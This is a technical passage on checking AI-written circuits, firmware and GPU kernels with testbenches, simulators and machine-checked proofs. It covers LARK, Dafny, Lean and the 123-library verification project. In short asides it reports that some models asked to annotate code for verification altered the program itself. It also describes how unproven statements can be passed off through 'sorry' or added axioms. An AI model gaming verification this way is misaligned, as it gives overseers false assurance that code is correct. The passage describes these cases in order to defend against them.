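Letting the agents run their firmware and read its printed output raised the overall success rate only from 79.9% to 80.8%, because the agents broke almost as many working programs as they repaired. When they could also change sensor readings, press buttons and inspect the simulated components, the rate rose to 89.1%. A team that gives an agent a simulator should therefore also let it control the inputs.

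The agents still missed many faults they could have found. The researchers examined 501 attempts that failed despite full access. In 43.1% of them, the agent overlooked a fault visible in its own simulator output. In another 34.9%, it tested only normal inputs and never tried the case that would have revealed the fault.

### Testbenches and coverage

To test a circuit in simulation, engineers write a second program called a testbench. Its main parts are a stimulus that drives the circuit's inputs, a monitor that records the outputs, and a checker, which contains the oracle and decides whether those outputs are right.

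A 64-bit Johnson counter is a simple example. At each clock tick, it shifts its 64 bits right by one place and fills the leftmost place with the opposite of the bit that dropped off. The stimulus resets the counter to zero and runs the clock, the monitor records the 64 bits, and the checker compares them with the expected values. After 20 ticks, the leftmost 20 bits should be 1 and the rest 0.

Coverage measures how much of the circuit a test has exercised. Line coverage is the share of lines of code that ran. Toggle coverage is the share of possible signal changes, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, that occurred. After 20 ticks, 44 of the counter's bits have never changed, and it takes 128 ticks for every bit to change in both directions. Low coverage reveals gaps in the stimulus, but coverage doesn't measure whether the checker works, so a testbench with no checker could reach 100%.

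Testbenches take a lot of work. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification accounts for 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) estimates that a testbench for a moderately complex bridge (a circuit that connects two communication systems on a chip) requires 3,000 to 8,000 lines of code and 40 to 100 hours of engineering. A team short of hardware engineers will be tempted to have a model write the testbench.

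### How well models write testbenches

Early results were poor. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) compares three systems in which a model writes a testbench, each with a different way of correcting the model's mistakes. Their testbenches passed evaluation 52%, 70% and 72% of the time. In *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026), researchers trained a small model to plan tests, and it did better than the larger models they compared it with. But only 33.3% of its tests accepted the correct circuit, and it detected faulty versions 13.9% of the time.

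*Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes STG, a program that reduces how much of the testbench a model has to write. STG identifies a circuit's clock, reset, control and data inputs and builds the testbench from templates. For circuits without a clock, it tries every combination of control inputs, within a size limit, and adds random data. It then compares the outputs with those of a trusted circuit.

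The researchers took 156 circuits and had a model, GPT-OSS-120B, write about ten correct and ten incorrect versions of each, 3,046 in all. They judged every version with STG and with a testbench that the same model had written and could revise up to five times:

| | Model-written testbench | STG |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate | 92.4 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Line coverage | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| Toggle coverage | 85.4% | 95.8% |
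| Circuits judged correctly | 90.6% | 97.5% |

The model-written testbenches ran 94% of the lines but still passed 193 wrong circuits that STG rejected, about one in eight of all the wrong circuits. The comparison favours STG, because it always had a trusted circuit to compare with, whereas the model's method was designed for cases where none exists. Some of the difference may therefore come from the trusted circuit and not from the templates.

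Other researchers have also had success with templates. *HAVEN* (2026) has a model plan the testbench but uses templates for the code that communicates with the circuit. When models write that code, common errors include wrong signal names and waiting forever for a reply. Zheng and colleagues conclude from their survey that models are most useful for planning and repair within a fixed structure like this. They consider the quality of the oracle a central unsolved problem.

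Testbenches written by people can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues found that VerilogEval, a widely used benchmark, changed a circuit's inputs and checked its outputs on the same clock edge, without specifying which happened first. As a result, some correct circuits failed. Adding a short delay before each input change solved the problem.

### When one model writes the circuit and the testbench

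When a model writes both a circuit and its testbench, a failed test may be the fault of either one. In a Johnson counter example from Shen and colleagues, the model's circuit was correct from the start, but its testbench read the output at the wrong moment and contained a wrong expected value. The first round produced four mismatches, and the model corrected the testbench in three revisions, one of which changed only the comments. With a lower limit on revisions, the researchers' system would have discarded the problem even though the circuit was correct.

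This outcome was relatively harmless, because a false alarm at least leads someone to look. If the model had misunderstood the counter in the same way when writing both the circuit and the testbench, the wrong circuit would have passed. One precaution is to generate the testbench from the written specification alone, without access to the circuit, as the system in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) does. This prevents mistakes in the circuit from being copied into the testbench, but both could still be based on the same misreading of an ambiguous specification.

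A team with few hardware engineers can also write the expected behaviour in a language that more people read. In AutoBench, one of the systems in Zheng and colleagues' survey, the model writes the checker in Python, partly because models write better Python than Verilog. Someone who knows what the counter should do but has never used Verilog could review the checker.

### Wrong values that stay in memory

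Many circuits store values for later use, so a fault may not affect the output until long after it occurs. In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had four agents design circuits that run language models. Such a circuit produces one token at a time and saves intermediate results for the tokens that follow. If the next part of the circuit is busy for a few clock cycles, a faulty design may save the same result again while it waits. In a small example that the researchers built, the stored values were wrong from step 2, but the circuit did not produce a wrong token until step 6, so a test that checked the tokens for only five steps would have missed the fault.

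In a simulator, a tester can check stored values as well as outputs. The researchers had a reference program that gave the correct stored values at every step. The final evaluation accepted 144 of 384 attempts when agents received feedback only on wrong outputs, 208 when the feedback also revealed that some stored value was wrong, and 295 when it identified the first wrong value.

Acceptance was still weak evidence that a design was correct. The researchers ran 69 accepted designs on 32 new sequences each. In 96% of the 2,208 runs, the output was correct throughout the first 32 steps, the length the original tests had required. But the 85 failures were spread over 45 designs, so about two thirds of the accepted designs had a fault. Only 9 of the failures occurred with new input alone. The others occurred only under less convenient conditions, such as slow memory or a reset after the circuit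 had done some work. A stimulus should include these conditions even if the specification mentions them only briefly.

### What is too large to simulate

For a small circuit, a testbench can try every input. A circuit that combines two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion pairs a second, trying them all would take

$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^9} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds} \approx 585 \text{ years}.$$

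Even a thousand simulators working together would need seven months to try every input. This is one reason circuit designers also use formal equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits give the same outputs without trying each input.

The problem is worse when a circuit stores values, because the order of the inputs also matters. Huang and colleagues tested a circuit that looks for one particular sequence of 15 bits. Any 15 random bits have a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching it. With random inputs, the simulation never reached four of the circuit's 15 internal states. STG reached all 15 after determining which input leads from each state to the next.

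Quantum programs reach a limit much sooner. To describe $n$ qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, a full simulation generally stores $2^n$ complex numbers. At 16 bytes each, it needs

$$16 \times 2^n \text{ bytes}.$$

Simulating 30 qubits in full takes about 17 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good laptop. Each extra qubit doubles the amount, so 50 qubits take about 18 petabytes, around a million times as much. Shortcuts exist for some programs, such as those using only certain simple operations, but people have little reason to run an easily simulated program on a quantum computer. Full simulation therefore fails at the sizes where the machine would be most useful.

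Real qubits are also noisy. A complete description of a noisy state of $n$ qubits takes $4^n$ numbers instead of $2^n$, so 15 noisy qubits need as much memory as 30 perfect ones. A team can test its program on a few qubits and check that the results follow theory as it adds more. This should catch many ordinary mistakes, but it can miss a fault that appears only at full size.

### Code that passed in simulation and failed on the device

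Wang, Wang and colleagues' FPGAgent writes programs in a form of C++ that software turns into circuits, then runs them on an FPGA. In one example, the code was set to run every repetition of its loops at once. It passed its simulation tests, but the resulting circuit needed so many long connections that the software couldn't fit the wiring onto the chip.

That failure is obvious, but other designs ran on the chip and gave different answers from the simulation. For example, arrays can behave differently once they become blocks of memory on the chip, and ordinary simulation doesn't fully check some instructions for running stages in parallel. With the weakest of five models, 10 of 78 tasks had such mismatches. After the researchers added known examples of these errors and their fixes to the model's prompt, only one mismatch remained.

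Speed estimates can also change once a circuit is laid out on the FPGA. In another part of *AIChipBench*, agents tried to make correct circuits at least 5% faster without making them much larger. By the evaluator's estimate, 569 attempts succeeded. The researchers then used software to place each circuit's components on the FPGA and connect them, which determines how fast the circuit can really run. After this step, 74 of the 569 improvements (13%) disappeared.

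A good simulator can match simpler devices very closely. Zhao and colleagues took 30 firmware programs that had passed in EmbedGym and 30 that had failed, and ran them on real boards. All 30 that had passed worked, and 29 of the 30 that had failed showed the same fault. With a sample of 30, the true share of passing programs that work on real boards could still be as low as 89% by Wilson's method.

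The one mismatch involved a compass sensor. According to its data sheet, the sensor doesn't update its readings until the program has read all three axes. The firmware read only two, so the heading froze in the simulator. The firmware worked on the board because the sensor there was a compatible copy without that restriction. If the team had tested only on its own board, it would have accepted firmware that fails with the original part.

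### Who checks the simulator

For an established chip, a team can run the same code in the simulator and on the device. In *Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer*, Mittag, Brechtel and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve signal-processing kernels that Claude Fable 5 had written for a commercial radio chip. The simulator predicted the exact number of clock cycles for all twelve, the longest of which took 248 million.

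Running the kernels on the chip revealed mistakes in the test software rather than in the kernels. One script skipped tests because a software package was missing, then reported success. Someone reading the summary could not have told that any tests had been skipped. A team should therefore count the tests that ran.

When the hardware is new, the manufacturer may be the only one able to validate the simulator. Before the first chips exist, its engineers can compare the simulator with the detailed circuit design, which they can run in a slower simulation or on FPGAs. A customer usually has neither the design nor the chip, but can ask the manufacturer which programs the engineers used for the comparison, what differences they found, and which version of the chip the simulator represents.

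A customer could instead have an agent write a simulator from the manual. In *SimulatorCoder* (2026), a model wrote simulators for AI accelerators, and the researchers checked the cycle counts against an established simulator. That check isn't possible where no established simulator exists. If the agent that writes the kernel relies on the same manual, any error in the manual will affect both programs, so the simulator won't reveal it. This is a risk even for a chip already on sale. Mittag and colleagues' agent recorded 61 facts about such a chip, two of which contradicted the manual.

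Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by using evidence from outside the data sheets. One agent wrote the model of each component. Another, which couldn't see the model's code, tested it with driver libraries, the software people already use to control the real component. A person approved the specification at the start and tried working firmware on a real board at the end. These two steps took the person 4.6 minutes per task in total. This method suits components that have been on sale for years, but a new chip may have no driver libraries except the manufacturer's own.

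The first boards to arrive are useful for checking the simulator as well as the code. A team can start with short programs that each test one feature the code depends on, such as how the chip rounds a number or what happens when two parts of it write to the same address. It can then run a random sample of the code that passed in simulation on the boards. If a board and the simulator give different results, the engineers should find out why before they trust the simulator's other results, because the problem may affect every program that uses the same feature.

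## Proving that the code meets its specification

A test on a real board or in a simulator covers only the inputs that someone runs. Formal verification can cover every possible input, because it proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Someone still has to write the specification, and the proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, which may differ from the real machine.

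### Asking a solver for a counterexample

The specification of a function usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true before the function runs, and the postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. Take the GPU kernel that skipped its last block. It needs a function that works out how many blocks of 256 cover a list of $n$ numbers. The precondition is that $n$ isn't negative. The postcondition is that the number of blocks times 256 is at least $n$. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the faulty version looks like this:

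```
method Blocks(n: int) returns (q: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures q * 256 >= n
{
  q := n / 256;
}
```

The verifier passes the problem to an automatic solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Here it looks for values that meet the precondition, follow the code and break the postcondition:

$$n \ge 0, \qquad q = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{256} \right\rfloor, \qquad 256q < n.$$

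A solver might return $n = 1$ and $q = 0$. Here the function gets a list of one number and returns no blocks, so the number is left uncovered. An engineer can run this counterexample as an ordinary test.

The corrected function uses $q = \lfloor (n+255)/256 \rfloor$. Rounding down loses less than one whole block, so

$$n + 255 < 256q + 256, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n < 256q + 1.$$

Both sides are whole numbers, so $n \le 256q$, and no counterexample exists for any $n$. The solver proves this using the rules of arithmetic, without trying each value.

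The result still depends on how the model represents integers. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, but a signed 32-bit integer stops at 2,147,483,647. If $n$ is 2,147,483,393, then $n + 255$ is one too large and typically wraps round to a negative number, so the function returns a negative block count. A solver that models 32-bit arithmetic can find this case. The team could then add a precondition that $n$ is at most 2,147,483,392, and the verifier would check it wherever the program calls the function.

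A bank could use the same method on rounding, where Ferenczi and colleagues' tests had detected none of the planted faults. Suppose the COBOL program charges 5% interest on $a$ cents and rounds to the nearest cent, while the Java drops the fraction. The bank can ask a solver for an amount on which they differ:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{a}{20} \right\rfloor \ne \left\lfloor \frac{a+10}{20} \right\rfloor.$$

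One answer is $a = 10$, because 5% of 10 cents is half a cent. Nobody has to guess where the boundary is. Writing two formulas by hand is easy for a single calculation, but a 33,000-line program needs a tool with an exact definition of every COBOL statement.

### Loops and longer proofs

Loops are harder, because a solver doesn't know how many times a loop will run. Suppose the function instead adds one block at a time until the blocks cover the list:

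```
q := 0;
covered := 0;
while covered < n
  invariant covered == q * 256
{
  q := q + 1;
  covered := covered + 256;
}
```

A loop invariant is a fact that remains true after every pass. Here it is `covered = q * 256`. Both sides start at zero and each pass adds 256 to both, so they stay equal. When the loop stops, `covered` is at least $n$, so `q * 256` is too. Given the invariant, the solver can do these steps by itself.

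Finding the right invariant often takes skill. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes such annotations as a barrier for most developers, who have never studied the logic behind them. It presents a tool that uses a language model to suggest annotations. Verifiers similar to Dafny include Verus for Rust, SPARK for Ada, and VerCors for parallel programs such as GPU kernels.

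Some proofs are beyond an automatic solver. A person or an agent can then write the steps in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq), which checks each one. Many steps can still be automatic. In Lean, the whole proof about block sizes fits on one line:

```
example (n : Nat) : n ≤ (n + 255) / 256 * 256 := by omega
```

`omega` is a procedure for whole-number arithmetic. It searches for a proof and writes out the steps, which Lean's proof checker then verifies.

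### Accepting a proof from an author nobody trusts

Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, just as anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how someone found the two factors. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. If an agent makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. The checker is also a small program, so specialists can examine it far more thoroughly than they could every proof.

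A team can therefore accept a proof that none of its members could follow, provided it guards against a few ways of getting unproven statements past the checker. In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation points out, in its account of some Lean proofs about the RISC-V family of processors, that a theorem is only as trustworthy as the axioms it depends on, and that a false axiom can make every statement provable. Those proofs use four explicit axioms, one of which switches off an optional feature of the processor model. A Lean command can list the axioms behind any theorem in seconds, including the one that `sorry` uses.

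The agent may also change what it was supposed to prove. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) report in *LARK* that some models asked to annotate a program for verification have altered the program instead. The team should keep the program and the theorem's statement in files that the agent can't edit, and have the checker combine them with the agent's proof.

Everything else that has to be right belongs to the trusted base. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes running random inputs through a verified Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The inputs exposed a buffer overflow, in which the program wrote past the end of a block of memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, which the proof had assumed was correct. Solvers often belong to the trusted base too. If a solver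 reports that no counterexample exists, a team has to trust that result unless the solver also produces a proof for an independent checker.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

For decades, few teams could afford to prove that their code met its specification. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

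Agents have greatly reduced the time it takes to write proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line Rocq proof about a compiler, which took about 96 hours with an agent. Similar work by hand had taken several months. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October, describes a much larger project. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of Rocq in total. About 600,000 of those lines are for a program of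 18,000 machine instructions, or around 33 lines per instruction, though nobody has to read them.

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to open-source software and looks for crashes. Short test programs pass each input to a library. The researchers turned 239 of these test programs into formal statements, and Claude proved for each that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). Testing could not cover every input below that limit, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

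The guarantee depends on a model of a single-threaded program running on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. The guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs, other entry points or faulty hardware. Most servers use other kinds of processor, and these proofs don't cover the same source code compiled for those processors, because the compiled program is different.

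Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed, and wrote patches for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies only to the patched version. The figure of 123 leaves out the targets that Claude could not prove, so it isn't a success rate.

The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look stronger than it is. The seL4 proof showed that the operating system's core does what a detailed specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that programs don't crash or misuse memory. A decompression library could meet both of those conditions and still return the wrong file. Claude did prove the stronger result that the zlib code in Linux follows the published standard for that format.

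The weaker property is especially useful to a team without experts because it is nearly the same for every program. The team can require that an old simulator not crash without knowing what it computes. A laboratory could use a proof of this property to rule out memory errors caused by a malformed input file, though the proof would not reveal a wrong sign in an equation.

Verifying compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler and makes the source language less important. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V. The method could in principle cover any program that compiles to x86, even if no verifier supports its source language. So far it is a demonstration, not a tool that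 a bank could use.

### Proofs about GPU kernels

GPU kernels are short and usually have a reference implementation, so they suit formal proof better than most code. They can also contain data races, which are hard to find by testing. A data race occurs when one thread writes to a memory location while another reads or writes it, and nothing determines which access happens first. The result can depend on timing, so a faulty kernel may pass every test on one GPU and fail on another.

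In ProofWright, a system from November 2025, agents add annotations to CUDA kernels so that the VerCors verifier can check them. It established memory safety and freedom from data races for 74% of the kernels in its evaluation. Its proofs that a kernel computes the right function were limited to the simplest type, in which each thread calculates one output from the matching input.

Volta compares two kernels by running both with symbols in place of numbers and checking that the resulting formulas agree. It can handle more complicated calculations, but its reference is also a low-level kernel, which someone has to trust. Zhang and colleagues, who built a competing system, say that Volta's evaluation checked only the first pair of thread blocks, which is enough only if the other blocks behave the same way.

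LARK, from November 2026, compares a kernel directly with its PyTorch reference. It gives the example of a kernel that multiplies matrices in about 300 lines of PTX, Nvidia's low-level GPU language. A group of threads copies a piece of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the pieces, then copies the next ones over them. The kernel needs a barrier, an instruction that makes every thread wait for the others, between the multiplication and the next copy. Without it, a fast thread may overwrite numbers that a slower one is still reading.

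LARK first divides the kernel into phases separated by barriers. Let $W_i$ be the set of memory locations that thread $i$ writes during a phase, and $R_i$ the set that it reads. Any two different threads $i$ and $j$ must satisfy

$$W_i \cap W_j = \varnothing \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_i \cap R_j = \varnothing.$$

In the example without the barrier, the second condition fails, and LARK returns the two threads and the location where they collide.

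This step also makes the rest of the proof manageable. Thousands of threads can interleave in far too many ways to consider. If no two threads interfere within a phase, the order makes no difference, so LARK can treat them as running one after another. An agent then splits the kernel into segments, such as the body of a loop, and proves in Lean that the segments together do the same as the original. Other proofs connect the segments to the PyTorch program. The final theorem is

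$$\text{for all } x \text{ and } \sigma: \quad \text{In}(\sigma,x) \;\Rightarrow\; K(\sigma) \text{ finishes, and } \text{Out}(K(\sigma)) = S(x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\sigma$ is the state of the machine before the kernel runs, and $\text{In}(\sigma,x)$ means that $x$ is in its agreed place in memory. $K(\sigma)$ is the state afterwards, $\text{Out}$ reads the output from it, and $S$ is the PyTorch reference. The theorem covers every starting state that holds the input, so a kernel can't pass by relying on an old correct answer left in memory, as the kernel that skipped its last block could.

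Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five kernels that combine several operations, using an average of 107 million input tokens per kernel. GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 single-operation kernels in PTX but only one of the five combined ones, and it used more than 600 million tokens on one of the other four without finishing. Every failure in PTX and CUDA occurred because the model ran out of attempts or money, not because the kernel was faulty, so the lack of a proof is poor evidence that code is wrong.

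The researchers also planted 42 faults in verified kernels, and LARK rejected every one. A sound system has to do this, but a system that rejected every kernel would get the same score, so the number of correct kernels LARK accepts is more informative.

They then took ten kernels at random from well-known open-source projects, and nine passed. The tenth, a softmax kernel from a project called llm.c, contained a real data race. One thread reads a neighbouring output value while another thread is writing it. The kernel then discards the value it read, so the race doesn't affect the answer and comparing outputs could not reveal it. LARK rejects even harmless races like this one, which is strict but reasonable, since a later edit might use the value.

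All ten kernels needed small changes before LARK could read them. Most changes preserved the code's meaning, but nine kernels had at least one that didn't, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The theorems are about the changed versions, so someone has to judge whether each change matters. LARK also rejects kernels that use some features of modern GPUs, including several 8-bit and 16-bit number formats and instructions that copy data in the background. Many of the fastest kernels depend on these features.

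### What a person still checks in LARK

Agents write LARK's proofs, but they don't decide what the proofs have to show. The trusted base is fixed before the kernel exists, and the system prints it with every result:

| What the proof takes for granted | How someone can check it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the GPU's memory, threads and barriers | Review by an expert on the hardware | Once, with additions for each new target language |
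| The meaning of each instruction | The same review, and comparison with a real GPU on random values | Once per target language |
| The Lean version of the PyTorch reference | Reading it, and testing it against PyTorch | Once per task |
| The kernel's inputs, memory layout and number of threads | Comparison with the program that will call the kernel | Once per task |
| Lean's proof checker | Other users rely on it too, and a second checker can repeat the work | Rarely |

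An agent writes the Lean version of the PyTorch reference and no proof covers it, so that row deserves the most attention. The person who checks it needs to understand the operation and some Lean, but not GPUs. The first two rows need a GPU expert, but the expert's work on them applies to every later kernel. If a model writes 500 kernels for a chip, checking those two rows is a much better use of the expert's time than reading every kernel.

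The theorem also doesn't cover some things a user might expect it to. LARK models memory as unbounded, so it doesn't show that a kernel stays within the memory allocated by the calling program, which VerCors can check. LARK's integers are also unbounded, so it would miss the overflow that occurs when $n + 255$ is too large for 32 bits.

### Why exact arithmetic can hide a fault

LARK and Volta treat floating-point numbers as exact. This makes proofs much easier, because the order of additions no longer matters. But it also hides rounding faults, such as the one in GPT-5.5's variance kernel. That kernel's formula is correct in exact arithmetic, so it would pass this kind of proof.

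LARK leaves rounding to tests and states the tolerance beside the theorem. That disclosure is honest, but relying on tests here is not very reassuring, because KernelBench's tests missed precision faults more often than any other type. A team that combines such a proof with ordinary tests should focus most of its testing on large values, long sums and low-precision formats.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) takes the stricter approach of proving that a kernel performs the same 32-bit floating-point calculation as its reference. In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to write a kernel that finished a matrix calculation by applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel returned zero for any number less than zero and left every other number unchanged. This is correct for exact numbers, but floating-point formats have a separate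 negative zero, which doesn't count as less than zero. The kernel therefore returned negative zero where the reference returned ordinary zero. The proof failed, and Opus eventually wrote a version that passed.

Another case involved NaN, the value a computer produces for a calculation with no valid answer, such as 0 divided by 0. In all five attempts at a softmax kernel, GPT-5.6 Terra found the largest number in a row with a function that ignores NaN, while the reference's version returns it. The practical effect may be small, because in softmax the NaN would normally spread to the whole row through the sum anyway. In a kernel that returned only the largest number, the same mistake would hide a sign that something had gone wrong earlier.

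Functions such as the exponential also cause difficulty because the last digits of their results can vary between machines. Browne and colleagues represent the exponential by an unspecified function and require the kernel to apply it to the same values as the reference. The proof then holds whatever the function's exact results are, provided that PyTorch and the kernel use the same version. This is safe to assume if both run on the same GPU and call the same library routine, but not if the reference runs on a CPU. When GPT-5.6 Terra once used a faster, less accurate exponential, the system represented it by a different symbol, and the proof correctly failed.

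The price of this strictness is that it rejects good code. For matrix multiplication, the order of the additions is part of the specification, but fast kernels often get their speed by adding in another order. Browne and colleagues were not trying to produce fast kernels. For most users, the ideal theorem would lie between the two approaches and put a limit on the kernel's rounding error:

$$|K(x) - S(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every permitted input } x,$$

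where $K(x)$ is what the hardware really computes and $\varepsilon$ is an error small enough for the purpose. Neither system proves this.

The floating-point proofs are also about a version of the kernel in which the threads run in sequence. A small translator produces that version on the assumption that the kernel has no data races, which VerCors checks separately.

### How well models write proofs

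There is far less public code in verification languages such as Lean, Dafny and Verus than in Python, so a team could end up replacing one language that models handle poorly with another. This was a serious obstacle in early 2025. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* quotes results from VeriBench, a set of 113 tasks, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced Lean code that compiled for only 12.5% of tasks.

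In early 2026, models could still write correct code much more often than they could prove it correct. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* compared the two on 20 Lean tasks, using models up to Claude Opus 4.7. The share of tasks with code that passed tests was at least 75 percentage points higher than the share with a completed proof.

Newer models working as agents do far better. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, found that the agent could do many proof steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

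The recent kernel experiments give success rates on work closer to a company's own:

| Proof language | Task | Model | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 30 kernels, same floating-point result as the reference | Claude Opus 5 | 30 |
| Lean | The same 30 problems | GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 |
| Lean | 12 single-operation PTX kernels, exact arithmetic | GLM 5.3 | 10 |
| Lean | The same 12 | GPT-6 Luna | 3 |
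| Lean | 5 combined PTX kernels, exact arithmetic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 |
| VerCors | 30 kernels, memory safety and no data races | Claude Opus 5 | 23 |
| VerCors | The same 30 problems | GPT-5.6 Terra | 23 |

In Browne and colleagues' experiment, the models wrote both the kernels and the proofs, whereas LARK's models all worked on the same ready-made kernels. Browne and colleagues allowed each model up to five valid attempts at each of the 30 problems. Opus 5 achieved both kinds of proof for 22 problems and GPT-5.6 Terra for 11. The researchers had picked problems that their translators could handle, so a team with a mixed collection of kernels should expect lower rates.

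The seven kernels that failed VerCors were not necessarily unsafe. In one matrix multiplication, Opus 5's code was safe from the start, but VerCors could not confirm this until the model stated how large the memory buffers were and repeated this as a loop invariant, leaving the kernel itself unchanged.

Recent success rates for Dafny and Verus are harder to find. Willison (2025) mentions a March 2025 JetBrains study in which the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave promising results in both. In the 123-library project, Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. This shows that large Verus proofs are possible, but a success rate can't be estimated from one example.

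Evidence from SPARK, a niche language, is encouraging. Vaughan (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote security software in SPARK together with its proofs. After every edit, the agents ran SPARK's verifier, then ran tests with published answers, and then checked that the software could communicate with established programs such as OpenSSL. The human supervisor wrote no code or proofs, but gave general direction and compared the specifications with published standards. Most specialist software has no such standards, so the supervisor's job would be harder there.

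A shortage of training data does less harm in proofs than in programs. A model trained on little Racket may write a program that runs but gives the wrong answer. If a model trained on little Lean writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it, so the error wastes time and tokens but lets nothing false through. The definitions and the theorem's statement can still be wrong, and the checker can't detect that. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specification and modelling.

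### Languages and chips with no formal definition

A proof about a program needs a formal semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what every statement or instruction does. Some widely used languages have tools that supply one. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses existing tools to translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems complete the proofs. Such tools normally don't exist for a company's private language or a newly released chip.

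An agent can help to write the missing definition. Even Python has no precise definition. CPython, a C program, runs almost all Python code, and in practice its behavior defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs, and a second agent had to approve the result. By November 2026 they had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and filed 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reported bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

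A company could do the same with the interpreter or compiler for its private language, which is probably much smaller than CPython. It would not need many people who know the language, because the existing program supplies the expected results. But any later proof would depend on this differential testing, which can miss rare cases. If the Lean copy differs from the real interpreter in one of those cases, a proof could be valid for the copy but wrong for programs in use.

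If the language compiles to a better-known one, the company may not need a definition of it. BMW's team, for example, could verify the Java that its generator produces. The proof would cover the program that runs, including any mistakes the generator introduced, but someone would have to redo it whenever the generator's output changed.

A new chip offers fewer ways around the problem. LARK supports PTX, CUDA and AMD's HIP, and its researchers had to add each language by hand. For an Ascend chip or a newer accelerator, someone would have to define the memory, the copying queues and every instruction that the kernels use. Tests on a real chip can confirm what each instruction computes, but they are a poor way to discover which orderings of memory operations are guaranteed, because a chip may follow an ordering in every trial even if it isn't guaranteed. The manufacturer has to supply that information,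 and a customer planning to verify kernels should ask for it before buying the chip, along with any formal model the manufacturer's engineers use.

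## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but someone still has to judge whether the specification describes what people wanted. Suppose a team wants a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output $b_1, b_2, \dots, b_m$ be in order:

$$b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_m.$$

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how little a valid proof can mean. The specification would also need to require that each value appear as many times in the output as in the input. If it required only that the same values appear in both, a program could still turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2.

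### A mistake that only a specialist would notice

Any programmer can understand what is wrong with the empty list. A rounding rule is harder. Suppose a bank pays 5% interest, rounded to the nearest cent. The exact interest on $a$ cents is $a/20$, so a model might require the result $q$ to satisfy

$$\left|q-\frac{a}{20}\right| \le \frac12.$$

For a balance of 1,234 cents, only 62 is acceptable. For 10 cents, the exact interest is half a cent, so both 0 and 1 are acceptable. One common convention rounds such ties up, which gives 1, and another rounds them to the nearest even number, which gives 0. The two conventions give different results for one balance in 40.

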